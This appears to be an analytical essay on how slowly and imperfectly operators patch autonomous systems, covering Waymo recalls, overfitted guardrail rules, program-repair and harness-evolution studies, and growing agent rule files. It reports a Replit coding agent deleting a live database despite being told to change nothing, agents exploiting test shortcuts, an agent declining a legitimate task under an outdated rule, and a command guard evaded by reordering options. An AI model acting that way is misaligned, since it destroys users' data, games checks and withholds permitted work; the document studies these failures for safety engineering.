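On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the fix, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's central finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, and investigators now want to know why.

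The fix could have done a lot of good even though most of the counted incidents came after it. The defective software had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when the fix was complete, whereas the following year contained roughly 35 school weeks. If investigators had counted 15 incidents before the fix and 25 after it, the weekly rate would have fallen from about 1.7 to 0.7. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is not public, so nobody outside the investigation can do this calculation with the real numbers.

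The finding does show that the fix did not end the violations. The bound from reliability engineering assumes that engineers remove a fault the first time it causes a failure, and in this case they did not.

Waymo replied, in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. It has also said its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If citations had continued at Austin's reduced rate of 0.7 per school week, Austin alone would have issued about 13 in the 20 or so school weeks between the end of March and early November. Zero citations is therefore good evidence of a real improvement, provided that the cameras and police were catching violations as reliably as before.

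But citations are an incomplete record of violations. Waymo's monitoring found the first known event, which drew no citation. The filing links only 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if the lack of citations since March means the violations have stopped, more than five months passed between the first known event and the last citation, about three times as long as the 56 days the fix took.

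### A restriction on the day of the flood

Waymo reacted much faster to a flooded road. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its fleet from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

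The restriction gave Waymo time to write a precise rule, but Waymo was still developing one, according to its 6 May filing. NHTSA replied that the filing did not describe the remedy and asked for an amended report.

On 20 May, 30 days after the first event, a downpour flooded parts of Atlanta and another empty Waymo got stuck in the water. Waymo said the storm had developed faster than its safeguards could respond. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the water trapped the car before the National Weather Service issued any flood alert and before Waymo's triggers took effect.

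The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, got stuck three times in one robotaxi trip during the same storm. Her car drove into one flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main.

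The restriction could be no more accurate than the forecast. It kept cars away from places where floods were likely but didn't make them better at judging a flood in front of them. Waymo then suspended its Atlanta service, a still coarser restriction.

In November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service there as well. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that stopped at flooded intersections and blocked other traffic. It isn't clear that this was the same failure. The car in April didn't stop when it should have, while some of the cars in November may have been right to stop but did so where they blocked traffic.

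### Closed lanes, twice

The construction-zone case went through all three stages, and then the problem came back. On 11 April 2026, one Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. On 19 April, five more did the same. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and limited freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of closures.

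Despite those improvements, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. They had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. The second explanation, as with the school buses, is a matter of ranking. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the causes.

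New software started to reach the cars on 16 June. It was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Every car had the software by 29 June, 79 days after the first event in Phoenix and 42 days after the cluster in the Bay Area.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the next recall covers eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on a Californian freeway. A day later, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding up traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then withdrew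 from freeways everywhere. The department said the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions taken after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo took one day to restrict its cars in May but was slower in the autumn, when 41 days passed between the start of the period covered by the recall and California's ban. The three incidents of 9 November came four days after the cluster on 5 November. One possible reason for the delay is that companies tend to treat early failures after a new patch as exceptions. Another is that the earlier incidents looked unrelated until the cluster.

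There were 13 events in the spring and 11 in the autumn, each over about 40 days, but the software may still have reduced how often cars entered the closed lanes they came to. Waymo had limited freeway driving during part of the spring, and its fleet had grown by the autumn, so in the autumn the cars may have passed many more closed lanes for each one they entered. The gap between the end of June and October could mean that the patch worked for three months, or only that the recall doesn't list anything earlier.

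### Half a year to remember an officer

The second recall Waymo filed in November followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. One officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view, the way ahead looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September. It finished on 6 November, 182 days after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

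Here the car had to keep an order in memory after the person who gave it was out of view, much as some shields have to store past positions to enforce a limit on acceleration. A scope restriction would have been awkward because officers can start directing traffic at any intersection without notice.

### A database behind a wall

Software agents are less well documented because their operators rarely publish timelines. One of the better-dated cases involves Replit, whose coding agent builds and runs applications for customers. In July 2025, the agent deleted investor Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to change nothing. He had given that instruction only in conversation, and the system had no layer to enforce it.

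Lemkin made the deletion public on 18 July. On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that over the weekend the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. An agent working on an application could then reach only the development copy.

That is a scope restriction, and its rollout began after about two days, though Masad didn't say when it finished. It is more reliable than the restriction on flooded roads because it doesn't depend on a forecast or on recognising a dangerous command. The agent has no access to the data it might destroy. Replit could move quickly partly because software developers ordinarily keep development and live data apart, so engineers already knew what to build. Masad's announcement could not show whether similar deletions stopped.

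### Three speeds compared

The times in the table start from the first known event in each case. "Precise rule" means software that changes the decision itself and has reached every affected system.

| Case | Time to a restriction | Time to a precise rule | Time until violations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Never imposed | 56 days | More than five months, judging by citations |
| Flooded roads | Same day | None by the filing of May 2026 | Recurred after 30 days |
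| Construction zones | About 9 days, and 1 day after the May cluster | 79 days | Recurred by the autumn |
| Officers' hand signals | None reported | 182 days | Not known |
| Replit's database | About 2 days, for the start of the rollout | Not reported | Not known |

Operators can evidently restrict a system within a day or two. A precise rule took between eight weeks and six months, even for a company with direct control over every car. This is slower than Sangfor's guardrail updates, which take 16 to 24 hours, but a text classifier doesn't have to be tested in traffic.

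The school-bus and construction cases also show that the second measure is a poor substitute for the third. A company that announces "fixed in 56 days" is reporting when it finished distributing software, but the people a constraint protects remain at risk until the violations end. Until then, a restriction protects them only if it covers the places where violations happen and stays in place until the precise rule has been shown to work.

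These cases are probably worse than average, because a patch that immediately fixes a problem nobody outside the company notices may never appear in a recall. The record therefore shows that some of Waymo's important patches failed, but not what share of all its patches fail.

### The missing denominators

Almost every figure above is a count of violations without a count of opportunities. For the school buses, we don't know how often a Waymo met a bus with its stop arm out in each city each week. "Thousands" a week could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and not every encounter is with a bus that has stopped. For the construction zones, we don't know how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly.

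With those numbers, the question about school buses would be fairly easy to settle. Suppose Waymo's cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week in the autumn of 2025 and passed two of them illegally, or one in 1,500. If the fix made violations ten times rarer, the new rate would be one in 15,000. When no violation occurs in n independent encounters, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. To show a tenfold improvement, Waymo would need 45,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 15 school weeks.

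Somebody would have to check those encounters independently. The cars' logs would miss any bus that the software failed to recognise, and those are the buses the cars are most likely to pass. Cameras on the buses don't depend on the cars' software, but not every district has them. Where both records exist, investigators could match them and estimate how many violations are missing from both.

The record of each violation would also need to include the software version and the cause. If most of the later incidents were like the one in January, in which a remote assistant gave the wrong answer, then the November fix worked and Waymo should have changed how its assistants work. If the cars were still driving on to get out of the bus's way, the fix failed. The public part of the query doesn't show which happened.

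Fixes for floods and closed lanes are harder to measure because the restrictions that protect people also keep the cars out of those situations. A car that stays in the depot during a storm doesn't show whether it can now recognise deep water, and a fleet that avoids freeways doesn't encounter closed lanes there. Waymo says it will continue to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Records of how often the specialists have to intervene per closed lane would be better evidence for lifting the freeway ban than another few months without incidents on ordinary streets.

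## Whether a patch covers more than the reported case

Waymo's school-bus fix changed how its cars ranked rules, but it didn't help in one case where a remote assistant told a waiting car that the rule requiring it to wait didn't apply. Every patch carries this risk, because engineers write it for the violations they know about, and it also has to handle cases that nobody has reported.

A rule *overfits* when it handles the cases it was based on well but new cases badly. In an enforcement layer, such a rule may be too narrow and let related violations through, too broad and block legitimate actions, or both. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a guard meant to stop coding agents from running "git reset --hard", which can discard uncommitted work. The guard searched each command for that phrase, so it blocked a harmless edit that only quoted it and missed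 the real command when an agent put an option after "git".

### Twenty emails and four rules

The table shows how many wrong decisions each of the four candidate rules for the salary report produced on 20 more invented emails with attachments.

| Emails | Right decision | Block that file | Block salary files outside payroll | Block all personnel data | Block all internal attachments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
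| 2 with the reported file, to other colleagues who don't need it | Block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 with other salary files, to colleagues who don't need them | Block | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 with medical certificates, to teammates | Block | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 with other salary files, to outside recruiters | Block | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 with the reported file, to the payroll clerk | Allow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
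| 2 with other salary files, each to the employee concerned | Allow | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 with a medical certificate, to the officer who records sick leave | Allow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 with schedules or minutes, to colleagues | Allow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Total false allows** | | **8** | **2** | **0** | **2** |
| **Total false blocks** | | **1** | **2** | **4** | **10** |

The two middle rules have the same accuracy, with four mistakes each, but the ban on all personnel data blocks every leak while the narrower rule lets two medical certificates out. Accuracy would be even more misleading on real traffic, where leaks are rare. If one email in 1,000 is a leak, a layer that blocks nothing is right 99.9% of the time.

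### How many cases it takes to pin down a rule

A flagged violation shows only that the rule must block one particular action. More flags never limit how broad the rule can be, because "block every email" is consistent with all of them. Demonstrations of acceptable emails do limit it, but "block nothing" is consistent with any number of them unless the learner knows what the senders were trying to achieve. A layer therefore needs both violations and acceptable cases, and it learns most from those close to the boundary between the two.

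For a finite list of candidate rules, learning theory gives a number. Take a rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all emails. The chance that it nevertheless gets n randomly drawn emails right is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). If the list H contains |H| rules, the chance that any rule this bad fits all n emails is at most |H| times as large. Setting that chance to d and solving for ε gives a limit that holds with probability 1 − d for every rule that fits all the cases:

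error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / n

With 1,024 candidate rules and d = 0.05, the numerator is 6.93 + 3.00 = 9.93. After 200 labelled emails, any rule that fits them all is wrong on at most about 5% of emails. After a single report, the limit is 993%, which rules out no error rate. Even with only the four salary rules as candidates, the company would need 88 labelled emails to bring the limit down to 5%.

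The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules. But a language model that can write any 20-word rule from a vocabulary of 1,000 words is choosing among 10^60 rules, and would still need about 2,800 cases.

A 5% limit on errors over all emails also doesn't ensure that a rule catches leaks. If leaks make up 0.1% of emails, a rule could miss every one and stay well within the limit. To limit the share of leaks that get through, engineers have to apply the formula to leaks alone, with n as the number of leaks.

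### Reports are not a random sample

The formula assumes that the n cases are drawn at random from the same mix as future cases, but complaints are not. Suppose colleagues receive 60% of the leaked files and report some of them, while outside recruiters receive the other 40% and never complain. A rule against sharing personnel data with colleagues, but not with recruiters, would fit every report. After 1,000 reports, the formula puts this rule's miss rate below 1%, but the rule misses 40% of leaks. More reports would lower the formula's estimate, but the rule would still miss 40%.

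Public records of AI incidents probably have gaps of this kind. Our World in Data, which republishes counts from the AI Incident Database, warns that the database likely undercounts incidents, especially in regions with little media coverage. The AI Incident Database itself points to legal liability, since companies know most about their own failures but a record of harm can help somebody sue them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and outsiders have even less reason to report those. None of these sources gives a rate of underreporting, because a catalogue of published incidents can't count the unpublished ones.

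Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study does contain a measurement, though from a single person's files. For six weeks he had a policy of logging every repeatable mistake that AI agents made in his repository. The log came to include 48 cases of documentation that had gone out of date, and 35 of these came from two audits on one day. Nearly three quarters of the known cases might therefore have stayed off the record if nobody had gone looking. (Some may have been too recent for anyone to notice.)

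He then planted 20 errors of seven kinds and had three models each search for them three times. They found the wrong job schedules every time, because another file directly contradicted them, but noticed wrong descriptions of what a script does in only a third of attempts. The errors they found therefore overrepresent schedule errors threefold relative to wrong descriptions. Office complaints may be similarly biased towards leaks that look wrong at a glance.

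### What happened in program repair

Software researchers have studied the same problem for over a decade. An automatic repair tool receives a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It searches for a change that makes the program pass them all.

Most of GenProg's patches only deleted functionality. Qi and colleagues found that a typical test suite had one test that triggered the fault and none that checked whether the feature worked. In an image-processing library, for instance, a safety check sometimes fired when it shouldn't. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code. A similar mistake in an office would be to delete the rule about salary files because an employee can't get her payslip.

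Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality. It found correct patches for three defects, one more than GenProg. They also reran GenProg with extra tests that exposed the errors in its earlier patches. GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and it produced none after they added tests for those as well.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting directly. They collected 998 faulty versions of small programs written by students and gave each program two independent sets of tests, one for making the patch and one for judging it. The median patch passed every test in the first set and 75% of those in the second. More thorough tests led to better patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, patching it was more likely to break working behavior than to add any. The same could happen to an enforcement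 layer that already gets most decisions right. The students' own fixes overfitted about as much as the repair tools' patches did, so the overfitting is partly due to having too few tests.

Patches that pass their tests are wrong much less often now that language models write them. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites earlier studies in which between 73% and 98% of test-passing patches were wrong. Ahmed and Shinnar (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, tested patches for real problems in open-source software. Of the patches that passed a visible test, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed hidden tests. The benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison.

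Ahmed and Shinnar also let the models keep revising patches that had failed the visible test. After revision, 22 more of Claude's patches passed it, but 14 of these failed the hidden tests. Revision still solved more problems than it broke, but passing the visible test became weaker evidence that a patch was correct. A company that has a model redraft a rule until it blocks the reported email should expect something similar.

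Hidden tests can also miss wrong patches. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) generated tests to find where accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' own fixes. They found differences in 29.6% of the patches. Many of these differences were harmless, but after manually checking a sample, they estimated that about 11% of accepted patches were wrong.

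Human reviewers are stricter still. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed patches by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68% of human-written patches. Some rejections were about style, so the share that overfitted must be lower than half.

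### Harnesses tuned to their own tests

*Harness evolution* is a closer parallel to patching an enforcement layer than program repair, which changes the program itself. In harness evolution, a model edits the software around an agent, including the agent's instructions, tools, memory and checks. The model reads records of failed tasks, changes the harness, runs the tasks again and repeats.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, suspected that reported gains came from two measurement flaws. Earlier studies scored a harness on the same tasks that had shaped it. They also didn't check whether the agent would have done as well with the old harness and a few more attempts. The new study used 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, three models, and a budget of five rounds or five attempts.

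When the editing model could see test results, evolving the harness raised the average share of tasks solved from 67.6% to 69.7%. Running the agent five times with the original harness and keeping an attempt that passed the tests gave 82.0%. Without test results, evolving the harness lowered the average slightly, from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's score fell by almost six points. Letting the model pick the best of its own five attempts gave 72.3%.

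The researchers then separated the tasks. They evolved the harness on 45, used ten more to choose the best version, and scored it on the remaining 34:

| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the edits were mostly shortcuts for particular tasks and that the method is prone to severe overfitting. The table shows that little carried over, but it is less certain that overfitting was the cause. In the earlier experiment, evolution had gained only about two points on the tasks it was tuned on, so there may have been little to carry over. The test was also small enough that it could easily have missed a real improvement of two or three points. With 34 tasks and two runs of each, one extra success is worth about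 1.5 points. The researchers suggest that a better harness may not help much on these tasks, since a capable model needs little more than a command line.

Evolution did much better on long games with unfamiliar rules. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, it raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2, compared with using the same budget to retry with a fixed harness. On a set of simulation games, the gains were 13% for Opus and 8.5% for GPT-5.4. But each harness was scored on the same game it had adapted to, so its changes didn't have to work on other games. The agents also received detailed feedback throughout, whereas an office guardrail gets only an occasional complaint.

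*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) supports the finding on transfer. A harness evolved on three tasks about optimising computer systems showed no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. The paper suggests that a larger and more varied starting set would help, but a patch usually starts from one report.

### Testing a rule on neighbouring cases

A company with one report can have a language model write variants of it. This worked well for Peng and colleagues' jailbreak guardrail, but variants test a rule only against the changes somebody thinks to make. A thousand variants that change only the employee and the recipient would not reveal that the rule misses pasted figures.

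Invented cases can also be too easy. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's audits, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of the planted errors but only about half of the real ones. Smith and colleagues likewise got better patches when they guided the repair with an instructor's tests rather than automatically generated ones.

Testing a patch on variants of the reported case also requires knowing the right answer for each variant. Yang (2017) describes Opad, a tool that generated new tests for patched programs and rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches. It needed no human help because it looked for crashes and memory errors, which are faults in any program. Sending an email to the wrong colleague causes neither, so someone who knows the office has to supply the right answers.

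Software that tries to recognise overfitted patches cannot yet replace that person. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) compared six such detectors with choosing patches at random to inspect. Random choice did better in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector, partly because the repair tools usually offered only a handful of patches for each fault. A developer could therefore find a correct patch, if there was one, after reading about two. A payroll manager could probably read two or three candidate rules just as quickly.

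The most useful cases for her to supply are *near-miss cases*, legitimate actions that closely resemble the violation. Two such cases, a salary file sent to the employee it concerns and the reported file sent to the payroll clerk, are enough to reject all four salary rules. The company then has no rule, just as GenProg had no patch after its tests improved, but it knows that somebody must write a rule of a different form. LiSA makes similar use of near-miss cases in its local rules, which record how allowed cases differ from blocked ones.

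Near-miss cases can be too specific. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that developers often write tests for one particular change, and that these tests reject other valid solutions. A case that requires the clerk to receive the file as an attachment would reject a good rule that sends her a link to a protected folder.

How engineers divide the cases matters as much as how many they have. If they randomly split 50 emails about the same employee between drafting a rule and testing it, a rule that blocks anything containing her name may score perfectly on both halves. It is better to hold out whole scenarios, such as every email to a recruiter or every medical certificate. Several recent harness studies do something like this. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) adds five benchmarks that were not used in the first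 stage of evolution, and *Bad Genius* (2026) compares a harness's gain before and after a change to the task. *HarnessCompass* (2026) also moves the finished harness to a different model. A company could do the same, since it will eventually replace its agent.

A stricter split raises the question of which cases a rule should cover. Nobody should fault a rule about salary files for failing to stop a leak of program code. The company should decide whether the rule should also cover medical certificates, and it should do so before seeing the scores. Otherwise it will be tempting to declare every failure out of scope.

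### Finding the cause before writing the rule

Some overfitted patches are wrong from the planning stage because they target a symptom instead of the cause. Wang, Pradel and Liu give an example from a mathematics library. A user reported that when a certain setting was off, the library rejected an ordinary point for having imaginary coordinates. The test for imaginary numbers always returned true with that setting off. The developers corrected the test. An AI tool's patch skipped the test whenever the setting was off, which fixed the reported case but also let through coordinates that really were imaginary.

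According to *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), blaming the wrong cause is the most common serious mistake that language models make in program repair. The study also describes patches that change the right place in the right way but set a condition too broadly or too strictly, so a correct diagnosis doesn't determine how broadly a rule should apply. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had a separate agent look for the root cause of each failure before anything was changed, but this wasn't enough to fix the evolved harnesses.

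In the office example, diagnosis would still change the patch. If the company marked all personnel files as confidential, its original rule would stop the emails to recruiters without a new one. But that rule allows marked files to go to colleagues, so the reported email would still go through. The company needs both the marks and a rule about recipients, and someone who looked only at the reported email might have thought of only the recipient rule.

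### Judging a patch by later violations

All these tests rely on cases that somebody invented, selected or already had. The fairest test of a patch would use reports of the same kind of violation, made by other people after the patch was finished. Those people wouldn't know what was in the patch, and whoever wrote it couldn't have fitted it to their reports.

Counting complaints after the patch goes live can't alone show what share of leaks the rule stops. The emails it blocks never reach anyone who could complain, so all the later reports will be about its failures. A rule that stops 95% of leaks and one that stops 10% would both appear to have missed every reported case. NHTSA's count of school-bus incidents after Waymo's fix has the same weakness.

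The company could avoid this problem by introducing the patch in some offices before others. Offices without it would go on reporting leaks, and engineers could run the reported emails through the patched layer to see which it would have blocked. A reviewer who hasn't seen the layer's verdicts would use a definition written beforehand to decide which reports are of the same kind as the original case. The same reviewer would label a random sample of ordinary emails, plus some that the patch blocked, to check whether the patch catches leaks only because it blocks too much. Since people don't report every leak, the offices without the patch would also need a random audit. Otherwise, the test would be biased toward the kinds of leaks people report.

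Such a trial is slow. If the patch would have blocked 18 of 20 later leaks, the true share of leaks it would block could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. An office that has one leak a week, with one in three reported, would need more than a year to collect those 20, and its staff would be unprotected in the meantime. That is hard to justify for salary files. For serious violations, the offices that wait could send every suspicious email to a person for approval, and engineers could use the attempts that person stops in place of reported leaks.

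## What happens as patches accumulate

A trial like that tests one patch against the layer as it stood when the trial began. By the time the twentieth report arrives, engineers will have added other patches, and the combination can fail in ways that no test of a single patch would reveal. A new rule can reverse a decision that used to be right, two rules can require opposite actions, and a rule can keep blocking emails long after the danger that prompted it has gone.

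The best long-term records of accumulating patches come from coding agents. Their standing instructions are in files such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of a session, and version control preserves every addition and deletion. Most of these instructions are advice that no separate layer enforces, which matters when someone has to decide whether to remove one.

### Files that grow until somebody rewrites them

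*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 public code repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's life, an increase of 226%. The median file ended up with 39 instructions.

Rule sets grow partly because developers respond to the AI's mistakes. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 developers for *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, and 78% said they change their rules to correct such mistakes. The researchers could attribute only 32 of the 504 recorded changes they examined to a mistake. This gap may exist because fixing errors is more memorable than routine maintenance. In 22 of those 32 cases, the developer added a rule, often a prohibition, instead of editing or deleting one.

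Maintainers delete rules more slowly than they add them. Chakrabarti found that older rules disappear more slowly than new ones, the opposite of what would happen if people removed rules as they went out of date. He thinks maintainers forget why a rule exists and then don't dare to remove it. Testing is a poor substitute for remembering, because two rules may guard against the same problem, which returns only when both are removed. Checking every combination of 39 instructions would take about 550 billion tests.

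According to Chakrabarti's fitted model, maintainers never individually delete 74.5% of the instructions they write. A company that adds four rules a month would therefore keep about three of them, or 36 a year, unless it also removed rules in bulk. Two thirds of all disappearances came in single changes that removed at least three quarters of a file. Chakrabarti followed 52 files through such a rewrite, and they grew by 4.8% per change afterward, compared with 2.8% before.

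### New rules that break old decisions

*Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *harness-level forgetting* for regressions caused by changing an agent's harness while the model stays the same. Waymo's August 2025 release, which the company says started the school-bus violations, caused a similar regression in its cars.

To limit forgetting, Kang and colleagues keep a set of past cases as *anchors*. A proposed change must improve the current task, and it may break only a fixed number of the anchors that the agent currently gets right. The model that proposes changes never sees them. In one experiment, the researchers varied that number over a sequence of four reasoning tasks:

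| Anchors a change may break | Average final score | Average drop from each earlier task's best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 0.4 points |
| One | 63.5% | 1.2 points |
| Three | 62.0% | 2.0 points |
| No limit | 60.1% | 3.5 points |

The strictest limit preserved the most but rejected some useful changes, so allowing one broken anchor gave the best average. An enforcement layer shouldn't apply that setting to every kind of error, since a company could refuse any change that lets a salary file leak and still tolerate one that delays a harmless email.

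Some forgetting occurred even when changes weren't allowed to break any anchors, because the anchors were only a sample of 80 cases from each earlier task. A patch that reverses 1% of old decisions has a 45% chance of passing a check on 80 random cases. If 50 such patches get through, and each breaks a random 1%, only about 61% of the old decisions remain. Reusing the same cases is also risky because, as *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) warns, some bad candidates pass by luck when many face one set of tests. The anchor set therefore has to grow with the rules, and some of the cases should be new each time.

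### Rules that contradict one another

The number of rule pairs that could conflict grows faster than the number of rules. Thirty rules form 435 pairs, and 300 rules form 44,850. If one pair in 10,000 conflicts, the smaller set probably has no conflicts and the larger one has four or five.

Suppose an early patch forbids the agent from sending medical data outside the company, and a patch two years later requires the agent to send sickness certificates to the insurer. Each patch was a sensible response to a complaint. VEPA's check for opposing rules would catch the conflict before release, but only if both rules were executable.

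It is unclear how much such contradictions harm agents in practice. Chakrabarti cites studies in which models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions grows, but Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions that found no significant effect of file length or conflicting instructions. In a related study, Cai and colleagues found that after developers changed a rule, the share of relevant project files that complied with it rose from an average of 49% to 72%. Compliance peaked at 76% with the change itself and fell to about 65% four or five changes later. Cai and colleagues suspect that longer contexts and outdated rules weaken the effect, but they didn't test either explanation.

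### Six weeks, 118 failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's case study, from October 2026, tracks what happens to rules once they are in use. He kept his job applications, language study and deadlines in one repository, which three AI agent tools edited daily. In about six weeks, he logged 118 repeatable failures. The same kind of failure recurred after a fix in 39 cases and did not recur in eight. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, because 53 of the fixes were less than a week old when the study ended and the records for the other 18 gave no evidence either way.

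The figure of 39 failures in 47 fixes is misleading, because a recurrence counted as soon as it happened, whereas a success needed at least seven days without one. Also, in 57 of the 118 cases, he had only corrected the faulty document, which could hardly prevent the next error. He answered 23 of the other failures with a written rule and 38 with code.

Outdated documentation was the most persistent problem, with 13 known recurrences and no known success. Each new automatic check stopped the form of error he had written it for, but a different form appeared within one to nine days. Some fixes also caused new failures. To stop agents from editing old copies of files, he added a timer that synchronised the files in the background. It set aside and reapplied unsaved edits 197 times, sometimes creating conflicts while an agent was working, so he had to write another patch to pause the timer.

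In Chakrabarti's repositories, the total text of the rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A size limit on the main file only moved rules into other files. He then cut the total by about a third by hand, but it grew by 27% over the next three weeks.

### Replaying old failures without their fixes

For five of the fixes, he also restored a copy of the repository from just before the fix and gave the agent, now running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the original task again. The agent tried each task three times without the fix and three times with it.

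| Old failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Discarding unsaved work | Command blocker | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
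| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the old failure did not recur, with or without its fix. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that rules can remain after the failures that prompted them have stopped.

Of the three cases, only the reversed decision tests that idea directly. In the dash case, a written ban remained in place throughout, so the replay tested only the automatic check. In the case of the unsaved work, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the blocker was never triggered. In the reversed decision, the fifth task failed because of another rule, which told the agent to put off optional work when a deadline was near. The agent read the real date from the computer's clock, mistook the old deadlines for urgent ones and declined the task.

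The study covers one repository, and its author designed the system, wrote most of the fixes and chose the cases to replay. Three runs are also very few, since an agent that fails 60% of the time has a 6% chance of passing all three. The original failures had mostly happened with other models, so the replay can't show that an upgrade fixed them. In a further test, an older model overestimated its working time in two of three runs both with and without the written rule, so the rule may never have worked.

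### Rebuilding from reasons

A company whose rules have become unmanageable can rewrite the whole set instead of adding to it. Chakrabarti's results suggest that the outcome depends on what information the rewriters have. When maintainers of real repositories rewrote their instruction files, they cut about 75% of the instructions, and compliance with the projects' requirements fell from 42.1% to 37.5%. A language model that had notes on why each instruction existed removed only 17%, and compliance rose to 44.2%.

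In a controlled experiment, models maintained a set of instructions for 51 rounds without being told the requirements. Without notes, the set ended up 211% larger than necessary. With notes on the failure behind each instruction, it ended up 1.4% larger than necessary and met just as many requirements. In a shorter version of the experiment, unrelated notes also made the set smaller but reduced compliance.

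An office should therefore keep the original salary report, the corrected decision and the near-miss cases alongside the rule. Engineers could then look for the smallest set of rules that gives the right decision in every stored case, and test those rules on cases they had held back. Recomputing a shield also starts from the full specification, but it can't restore a reason that nobody wrote down.

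### Limiting what one failure can change

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent harmful accumulation by requiring more evidence for broader changes. After each task, a language model reads what the agent did and an official verdict on the outcome, and may then edit the agent's safety instructions, memory, procedures, permissions and the policy for interpreting a separate guard model's output. The guard itself gets further training less often, from hundreds of tasks at a time.

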